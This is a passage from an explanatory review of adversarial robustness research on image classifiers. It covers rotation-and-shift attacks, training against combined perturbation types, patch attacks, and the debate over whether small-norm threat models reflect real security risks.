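An average of 50% was inevitable, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and each person had to agree with one of them. It is more informative that no network stood out. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues showed that a network with human-like categories would have scored about 86% and lowered the other networks' scores. Agreement stayed near 50% even for pictures on which all ten people gave the same answer.

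A second comparison avoids the forced average. The researchers showed the same pictures to 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that had not been used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were not significantly closer to people.

All 21 networks had adversarial training, so the study can't show whether ordinary networks would have done worse. Its results are therefore compatible with the evidence that robust training brings networks closer to human vision, but they show that a considerable gap remains. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within small balls around the training images. The generated pictures lie outside those balls, where the training gives no guidance but people still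 have clear opinions. Salvatore and colleagues' finding that even robust networks confidently classify images that look like noise is further evidence of this gap.

### Other sets of perturbations

The set S in the min-max formula does not have to be an ε-ball. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let S contain rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, or three pixels on CIFAR-10. People notice a 30-degree rotation but still recognise the object.

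This attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, and can try every combination of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, 775 in all. That reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.62% to 2.80%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) on the same three numbers reduced it only to 62.69%, while choosing the worst of ten random combinations reduced it to 20.13%. As the angle and shifts vary, the loss has many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck, but with pixel perturbations PGD usually reaches similarly high losses from any starting point.

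Engstrom and colleagues therefore handled the inner maximisation in training by trying ten random combinations per image and training on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as ordinary training. The table gives accuracy when the attacker tries every combination.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 1.20% | 6.02% | not tested |
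| Random rotations and shifts | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% |
| Worst of ten | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% |

Training against ℓ∞ perturbations gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and it made the MNIST network more vulnerable to them. Combining rotations and shifts with ℓ∞ perturbations reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

Other perturbation sets give the attacker fewer options. Redgrave and Czajka keep δ at zero on the pixels that matter most for the class, so that training doesn't destroy fragile but useful details there. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 83.85% to 86.07%, but lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 45.52% to 36.50% when the attacker could change every pixel.

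To defend against several kinds of perturbation, the trainer can let S be the union of their sets. The worst perturbation in a union is the worst one from any of its parts, so the trainer runs each attack and keeps the result with the highest loss. If an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss to 0.8 and a rotation raises it to 1.5, the network trains on the rotated image. The trainer can instead use both images and average their losses. In a test, the network counts as robust on an image only if it withstands every kind of attack on that image. A network that withstands each of two attacks on 60% of images might therefore withstand both on as few as 20%.

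In practice, such training has had limited success. On MNIST, researchers trained a network with gradient attacks under ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The network seemed to resist all three, but attacks that use no gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. It had learned to resist ℓ∞ perturbations and to mask its gradients for the other two. In a larger 2023 comparison described by Talluri, Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

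Visible patches need another set of allowed perturbations, in which the attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image but can change those pixels by far more than the ℓ∞ budget allows. Elsayed and colleagues reproduce a patch that makes networks output "toaster" from several viewpoints, and Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, also review attacks that use eyeglasses, altered stop signs and a 3D-printed turtle. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that such attacks are hard even to define mathematically, and argues that robustness to any single, simply defined kind of perturbation is probably not enough.

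### Is the ε-ball a realistic threat?

Gilmer and colleagues object that defences against small perturbations rarely address a real security problem. They ask researchers who claim to improve security to describe at least one plausible attacker who would have to follow the rules of the test. Only one of their five kinds of attacker must make changes that nobody can detect. Of the other four, one must preserve the content of a given item, one must avoid looking suspicious, one must include some required content, and one has no constraints.

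A limit on an image's distance from an original matters for security only if somebody would object to that distance. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person, for example, needs the victim to stay recognisable but doesn't care whether viewers notice an alteration. When someone wears a mask to fool a face recognition system, the size of the change has no meaning, because the system never receives an image of the face underneath.

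The usual reply, which Carlini and colleagues made in 2019, is that any reliable model should at least withstand small perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues accept that images close enough in norm look alike, although images can look alike without being close. The reply therefore holds as long as ε is small enough to preserve the class. That condition is doubtful for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and plainly false for some digits at 0.4.

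Ordinary networks fail even at perturbation budgets that are clearly small by human standards. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests on 200 species of bird, people almost never noticed perturbations of 1/255, but these reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.72% to 0.15%. The best adversarially trained version reached only about 44%. Such errors are unacceptable in a model meant to recognise birds reliably, whether or not a realistic attacker would cause them.

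Small perturbations work less well as the only target for training. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 missed real changes of digit more often than an ordinary network did. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the networks' labels match people's more often, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than the ordinary network.
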